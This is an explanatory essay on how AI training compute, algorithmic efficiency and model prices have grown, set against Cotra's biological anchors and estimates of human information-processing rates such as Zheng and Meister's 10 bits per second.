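AI systems have not become equivalent to people as a result. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six leading models attempted real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough to train a transformative model, meaning one that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Even assuming that a human lifetime is the right comparison, her median estimate was 10²⁷ FLOP, about 1,000 times higher, with a wide spread on either side. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

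Cotra's main reason was that AI models need far more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read. The game-playing system AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also thought evolution might give babies some knowledge that a model has to acquire during training, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects move.

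GPT-3's training used a similar amount of computation to a human lifetime of learning, but in a very different way. Its 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, spread over 100 billion seconds of reading, come to about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 1/300 of Cotra's brain estimate. The training therefore resembled a brain 1/300 the size of a human one reading for 100 lifetimes. That is a third of the computation in a human lifetime, but nothing suggests that a small brain can develop the abilities of a large one by learning for proportionally longer.

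The lifetime figure was one of six "biological anchors" in Cotra's report, and she gave it a weight of only 5%, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. One of her objections was that, if the lifetime anchor were right, companies could probably have trained a transformative model by 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies could have afforded that, but none had trained such a model.

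Cotra put most weight on three anchors that start from the size of a neural network. They use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Training computation is F × H × K × P^α. F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to judge whether the model did well. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of such trials the model needs. Cotra's central values were about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. Under the simplifying assumption of one trial per parameter, training takes 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with a horizon of one second and about 10³⁸ FLOP with a horizon of one year. Cotra treated K and α more carefully and got medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. She described the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty.

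Another anchor uses the number of parameters that would fit in the human genome. The highest anchor counts the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, as a small worm does. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The table compares these figures with Grok 4. The last two columns count from July 2025, the first with training compute growing fivefold a year and the second with it growing only at the pace of Moore's law.

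| Yardstick | FLOP | Grok 4 divided by yardstick | Years at 5 times a year | Years at Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 500 | already passed | already passed |
| Lifetime, with Cotra's adjustment | 10²⁷ | 1/2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 1/20,000 | 6 | 29 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 1/(2 × 10¹¹) | 16 | 75 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 1/(2 × 10¹⁴) | 20 | 95 |

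Cotra estimated the training computation required with 2020 methods, and better algorithms lower that requirement. The range of estimates is still so wide that whether AI is "past the human level" on this measure depends mostly on which estimate is used for comparison.

Grok 4 is a reason not to equate training compute with ability. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

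### How fast training compute has grown

The growth rate of training compute does not depend on any of these yardsticks. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known early estimate, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The 300,000-fold increase that AI Impacts quotes also comes from *AI and compute*.

OpenAI based this on 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In a later addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues added results from 1959 to 2012 and found a doubling time of about two years, close to Moore's law. They treated these older figures as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

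Alex Lyzhov reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2021, arguing that growth in training compute had stalled and that its doubling time had lengthened to more than two years. He pointed out that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a larger dataset of 123 systems to explain the disagreement between OpenAI and Lyzhov. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (range 17 to 29), which fits both the 18-month and two-year versions of Moore's law. From 2010 on, compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015, a few companies with large budgets began training models with around 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute for these very large models doubled about every 10 months. OpenAI's series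 started with ordinary models and ended with very large ones, which made growth look too fast. Lyzhov compared two very large models and found little growth between them.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large-scale group by judgment, justified the choice statistically afterwards, and said they were not confident in the distinction. A simpler explanation is that much of OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time may depend on how one counts the computation for a single system, AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov's comparison implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for that system, but Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. The new figure probably leaves out the games the program played against itself to generate training data, which used most of the computation. With the new figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months, which almost exactly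 matches the trend Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many models. Training computation had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for notable models, meaning those that were widely cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognized test. It had grown 5.3-fold a year for models among the ten largest when released, slowing to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Language models started small, and their training computation had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017. That growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the largest models of other kinds, around 2020.

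| Source | Models and period | Doubling time in months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018–2020 | more than 24 | less than 1.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
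| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, 2018–2024 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as updated in November 2026, is that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Comparing two individual models gives a result consistent with growth of four to five times a year. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and training Grok 4 about five years later took 5 × 10²⁶, an increase of 4.2 times a year.

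The check would have been less impressive if made in advance, using only data up to June 2020. On that data, Epoch's method gives growth in training compute of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The actual figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ is within that range, but after less than three years the high estimate is almost nine times the low one.

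Training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law in every long data series since 2010. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the ratio of training compute to the computation in a human lifetime of learning doubles 2.3 times a year, compared with once every two years under Moore's law.

### Where the excess over Moore's law comes from

Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. Training compute is a product of four things:

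training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × running time

AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization, meaning that the chips achieved 33% of their peak speed in practice, and estimated that training took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the two methods agree well.

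Suppose that training compute grows 5-fold a year while chips improve 1.4-fold, about the rate of Moore's law. Chip improvement then leaves a factor of about 3.6 unexplained. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which reduces the unexplained factor to 2.6. Chip utilization has risen perhaps 1.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, which reduces it further to 2.3, though only 22 models had usable data on utilization.

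Lower numerical precision accounts for some of the rest. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits rather than 16 can perform roughly twice as many operations per second. One such switch over five years would multiply speed by about 1.15 a year, though this figure is illustrative, not measured. The number of chips would then have to double every year to account for what remains.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth, in doublings |
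|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.0 | 44% |
| Better chips | 1.4 | 21% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| Lower precision | 1.15 | 9% |
| Better utilization | 1.1 | 6% |

The 44% for more chips is close to Epoch AI's estimates, which attribute 40% of the growth to hardware quantity among the ten largest models and 48% among the five largest. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, a larger share than in this example. Counting an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each as one FLOP overstates the growth from lower precision, because the 8-bit operation does less.

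Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in spending and gains in hardware price-performance. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 5.2-fold, close to the observed growth in training compute. By this estimate, spending accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in training compute and is the main reason it is outpacing Moore's law.

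Data on AI supercomputers, the clusters of chips on which companies train their models, support this. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), slightly slower than Moore's law.

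Supercomputer performance has therefore grown by a factor of 2.5 per year, only half the yearly factor for training compute. Longer training runs raise the 2.5 to 3.5. The remaining factor of 1.4 could come from better utilization, from companies giving a single run a larger share of their machines, and from lower precision, which Pilz and colleagues excluded by measuring everything at 16 bits.

### One exponential or a bending curve

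Between the 1950s and today, the doubling time of training computation fell from about two years to about six months, which suggests faster-than-exponential growth over the whole period. But the doubling time does not appear to have kept shrinking after 2010, as it would have if growth were steadily accelerating. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months for 2010–2016 and 6.7 months for 2016–2022, though the margins of error overlap.

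Epoch AI fitted four curves to the data since 2010: a simple exponential, an exponential whose growth rate changes once, an exponential with a sudden jump, and a hyperbola. It scored each curve on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters; lower scores are better. For notable models, the simple exponential scored 1,352 and the hyperbola 1,355, too close to rule either out. When Epoch resampled the data 1,000 times, the hyperbola scored better in about a quarter of the comparisons.

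The result is clearer for the ten largest models. Even after excluding AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, whose size distorted the trend, the simple exponential scored 222, the exponential with one change of rate 202 and the hyperbola 262, where lower is better. The hyperbola fit worse than the simple exponential in every sample. In the fit with a change of rate, growth slowed around 2018.

Epoch suggests that developers before 2018 could scale up quickly because their experiments were far smaller than the available hardware allowed. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed dedicated clusters. Epoch is not confident in this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's account, in which researchers seldom used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012, typically used one to eight from 2012 to 2014, and used 10 to 100 for large projects by 2016.

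The computation used to train AI is best described as growing exponentially at one rate until about 2010 and at a faster rate afterward, with a later mild slowdown among the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump around 2010, and Epoch has not ruled out smooth acceleration over the longer period. But the data include only 19 systems from the 58 years before 2010, and a single speed-up is not enough to show that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

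### Money, power and chips

Growth in training computation that comes mainly from spending cannot outpace economic growth indefinitely. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. By March 2025 the leading supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if current trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No existing industrial site uses that much power, so companies may have to spread a training run over several locations.

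The length of training runs has a limit of its own. A company that wants to finish a model by a given date must commit to its chips and methods when the run starts. Epoch AI estimates that hardware gets 1.35 times better for its price each year and algorithms 3 times more efficient, about 4.05 times together. A run of T years therefore delivers an amount proportional to:

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch's median estimate. Beyond that point, starting later with better technology produces a better model than training for longer. Epoch expects the largest language models to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced longer runs, growth would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

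Money does not yet appear to be limiting the growth of training compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

Power has also kept up so far. If Colossus's 300 megawatts had doubled every year from March 2025, it would have reached about 950 by November 2026, and Epoch AI describes the largest AI data centers at that date as approaching a gigawatt. Such a site takes about two years to build, so companies have to plan well ahead. The largest known data center, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that the largest data center's capacity will grow a little over twofold a year.

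Chip supply is the tightest of the three. Epoch AI reports that demand still exceeds supply, and that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training runs cannot grow 5-fold a year indefinitely while the supply of AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold. Longer runs and higher utilization cover some of the difference, and developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer that started with OpenAI's share and doubled it every year would have every AI chip in the world in about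 three years.

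## Gains from better algorithms

Developers can offset a shortage of chips with better network designs, training methods or training data, which let a model reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers call this reduction "algorithmic progress", although most estimates also include gains from better data.

Researchers measure gains from better algorithms by choosing a level of performance, finding the smallest amount of training compute that reached it in successive years, and fitting an exponential curve to the decline. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, for example, the gain is 2.8-fold a year.

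The growth in effective compute is this gain multiplied by the growth in physical compute. Suppose a company uses four times as much training compute as a year ago, and its methods are three times as efficient. It can now train a model that would have taken 12 times last year's compute with last year's methods. Its effective compute has doubled 3.6 times in a year (2 doublings from compute and 1.6 from algorithms), compared with half a doubling under Moore's law.

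### Image recognition and language models

Algorithms have kept up with hardware in other parts of computing too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several examples. Mixed-integer linear problems include many scheduling tasks. Between about 2001 and 2020, better software made programs for solving them 50 times faster, and better hardware made them 20 times faster. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others had stagnated.

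In AI, the best-known early estimate comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020). They rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, while Moore's law yields about an 11-fold improvement over seven years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives their rate as efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year.

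Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published image recognition results instead of rerunning old systems. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Their 95% interval, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives as 4 to 25 months, includes a rate slightly slower than Moore's law.

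Ho and Besiroglu's group then applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well each model predicts the next word of a text. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it trained on, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date, and estimated the growth rates from data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute from better algorithms. They found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7-fold growth a year, which people usually round to 3, and even the slow end of the interval is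 faster than Moore's law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly the same range, 2- to 6-fold a year.

At this rate, better algorithms would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so it contributed more. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

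The fit also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If those with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate might therefore be as little as a ninth of the published one, which would be far below Moore's law. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own work. But Whitfill and two colleagues estimated the rate at 3-fold a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

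### Catching up and moving ahead

More recent estimates use benchmark scores rather than next-word prediction, and they are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

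Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Two of the Llama generations give 4-fold and 5-fold a year, while the third, with a k of 0.12, gives 20-fold. Including the statistical error, the range runs from 1-fold, which is no progress, to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third result but found no strong reason to drop it.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured catch-up progress, which is how much less compute developers need each year to match the capability of an existing model. Epoch AI reports his median estimate as 16-fold a year and his overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites Scher among others, puts the top of the published range at 60-fold.

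Estimates of this kind often depend on a few models. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. It is much more likely that OpenAI already had better methods than xAI when Grok 4 appeared than that algorithms improved fivefold in a month. At that rate, they would improve 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

Catching up is also easier than moving ahead because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their data because this extra compute can distort the link between a model's capability and the compute in its final training run. Distillation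 also cannot push the frontier forward in the same way. A company whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can use distillation to reproduce most of that model's abilities with much less compute, but not to get a better model from another 10²⁵ FLOP.

The "densing law", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, concerns capability per parameter, as does the three-month halving in model size that O'Neill and colleagues cite. Halving every three months is a 16-fold reduction in size each year, but it doesn't mean that training compute falls 16-fold. Developers can make a model smaller and train it on more text, so that the number of parameters (N) falls while N multiplied by the amount of training text (D) stays the same. The smaller model then needs less compute to run but just as much to train.

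Ho's own guess for overall progress in training, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold in 2025.

This disagreement has a large effect on the comparison with people. Cotra's short-horizon estimate was that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year for the next five years, the requirement fell 243-fold, to about 80 times Grok 4's compute. If they improved 10-fold a year, it fell to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used five times that amount. The second result is hard to reconcile with what Grok 4 can do. Either Cotra's starting figure was too low, or a rate of improvement measured at capability levels that models have already reached does not apply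 to levels that no model has reached.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time from a small, modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The experiments also covered the change from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the basis of current language models. Together, all the tested changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their individual savings.

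They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It used 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and training text, which multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale. All other improvements multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

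Developers using little compute gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in ten years at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law. The part of the gain that does not depend on scale was 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year.

Scale dependence also means that the measured rate depends on what the new models are compared with. Suppose a company builds ever larger models of one fixed design, always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Its algorithmic progress would be zero measured against the Transformer but 63% a year measured against the LSTM. The company would have invented nothing in either case, but the LSTM falls further behind as the models get larger.

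The experiments used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures depend on extrapolating the results by several orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes assuming that progress is independent of scale as a weakness of existing estimates, and calls for measurements at several scales instead.

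*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the gains from better data and better model design separately. Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

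Using both, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year (error range 1.49 to 1.65). This is faster than Moore's law if doubling takes two years (1.41-fold a year) and about the same if it takes 18 months (1.59-fold). Over six years, the measured gain compounds to about 15-fold. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so here too the gains overlap.

Patel and Han think their experiment misses much of the progress at the largest companies. Many changes in model design keep very large training runs from failing but don't help small ones. Patel and Han also did not test text written by other models, a source that AI companies use widely. However, the gain from data could be smaller at large scale, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the newer datasets are also better selections from the same web pages, and there is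 a limit to how much selection can improve the data.

### The price of a fixed capability

Prices provide a separate measure of efficiency because they reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of language models from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

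The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on a set of difficult science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold a year on software engineering, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the fall in cost. To remove the effect of competition, one analysis was limited to models that anyone can download and run, which leaves sellers little room for profit. For these models, the cost of reaching a given science score fell 4.6-fold per year. Dividing by the improvement in hardware price-performance leaves a 3.2-fold fall per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

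This agrees well with the 3-fold yearly gain in training, but the agreement may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the gains in training and in running models have different causes, and that distillation explains most of the gain in running them. If so, cheaper answers are poor evidence that developers can train better models for less.

Other estimates of the fall in prices are higher. Stanford University's yearly AI Index report found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite an average fall of 13-fold a year across reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks. An earlier analysis by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

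Cottier and colleagues tracked the price per token. Newer models use many more tokens per question because they write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so the price per question has fallen more slowly. Their data also began in 2023, when the market was new and prices may have been falling unusually fast.

The best available performance became more expensive even as the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. For example, if the price per token falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the total cost rises 10-fold. On the science questions, they associated about half of the measured progress with higher spending per question.

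The trend in the price of a completed task at a given quality is less clear. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated that this price has risen since April 2025, but the uncertainty interval runs from a large fall to a much larger rise. The main problem is that the token counts all date from July or August 2026, and the study applied them to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their quality during the period. This is too little evidence to show that task prices have stopped falling, and it does not contradict the steep price decline on fixed benchmarks.

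### Whether progress has sped up

Algorithmic progress is faster than Moore's law by most central estimates in the table. The ranges are as published, converted to yearly factors where necessary.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | 1.41 | |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
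| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training study | Language models at the scale of leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, in Epoch AI | Catch-up on benchmark scores | 16–20 | 2–200 |

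The highest figures come from recent studies, but they don't establish that algorithmic progress is accelerating, because newer studies also used different methods. Those with high figures measure benchmark scores, which developers deliberately train for, while Patel and Han's experiment is just as recent and gives one of the lowest figures.

A better test compares earlier and later years within one dataset. Ho and colleagues did this with their data on language models, splitting it at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but only slightly, except for the 2017 split. The Transformer appeared that year, and a single important invention would produce such a jump without any lasting acceleration. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

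Their data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models. In another estimate, Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10-fold on science and mathematics benchmarks. The combined benchmark score has also risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. More compute, better software or both could explain the faster rise. But Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks software progress may have sped up. Companies publish little about the compute they use to train models to reason, so researchers cannot yet separate the effects of compute and software.

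Scale dependence is a reason to expect efficiency to grow at a steady rate, or even a falling one. In Gundlach and Fogelson's comparison with the LSTM, efficiency rises 63% a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, so efficiency is proportional to compute to the power of about 0.35. As long as compute grows exponentially, efficiency does too, with a fixed doubling time. If training compute grew only as fast as the supply of AI chips, 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would rise 37% a year by the same relationship, slightly below Moore's law. To do better, developers would need new methods that improve on the Transformer.

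## Rates of reading, attention and output in people and machines

Researchers have also compared how much information people and machines can take in and put out. One comparison measures both in bits per second, and another measures both in tokens of text.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so this rate is equivalent to picking one of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) equally likely options every second. They ran no new experiments. Zheng didn't believe the result at first and searched the existing literature for faster behavior, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

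The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about what a person will do next:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a. On its own this has no definite value for human behavior, because it rises with the precision of the measurement. Timing keystrokes to the millisecond makes every keystroke look like a choice among many more actions. Zheng and Meister therefore fix a task and subtract the variation that makes no difference to it:

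I = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A | C) is the uncertainty left for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero if the person makes no mistakes.

A fast typist can copy a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, rather than the five or six bits that a keyboard's dozens of keys would suggest.

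2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type more slowly than the typist in this example. The New York Times (2024) cites an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits per second.

People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. The record holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits in that time, or about 12 bits per second.

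The twelve activities that Zheng and Meister list range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 50 for recognizing objects, so their figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the spread comes from differences in how the bits are counted. An analysis of recorded speech in 17 languages gives 39 bits per second, but that figure includes much of the redundancy of language. The method they use for typing gives 13 for a narrator speaking at 160 words a minute.

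The senses take in far more than the 10 bits per second that people act on. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones of one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, which means people act on about one bit in every 100 million. The retina does a little of this filtering, since its million output fibers carry at most 100 million bits per second. The rest of the brain must then reduce the rate by a factor of 10 million, and nobody has explained this reduction.

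### Objections to the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, has quantified this objection. If each of 14 groups of joints can take 10 positions, and an observer records them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But this assumes that each group can jump to any position every tenth of a second, independently of the others, which is the same mistake as counting the keys on a keyboard. Joints move smoothly and together, so the true figure is lower, though the calculation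 doesn't show by how much.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point without disputing the number. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes grip, balance and constant correction by touch, but these add no bits because they all serve a single decision. Jiang also notes that every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies, so whether the mind can produce plans faster than the body can express them is an open empirical question.

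Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant of the kind Neuralink is developing would carry about 10 bits per second of a person's thoughts, no more than a telephone call. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom they thank in their acknowledgments, told Scientific American that perhaps no neural engineering could get around this limit. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people working with AI agents, uses a similar limit of about 20 bits per second for spoken instructions.

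The 10 bits per second figure also changes how human and machine memory compare. At that rate, a person who never slept for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and conclude that a brain never needs to hold more than about 5 gigabytes, even though its synapses could store up to 50,000. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is 16 times what Zheng and Meister say a brain needs but 1/625 of what its synapses could store. The 5-gigabyte estimate holds only if people learn almost nothing except what they consciously perceive. Zheng and Meister admit that unconscious learning could get around the limit, but say nobody has convincingly explained how.

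### A chip's data rate and its rate of decisions

Zheng and Meister expect machines to beat people at every current human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". This applies Moore's law to the rate at which machines make decisions, but that rate need not grow along with computing power.

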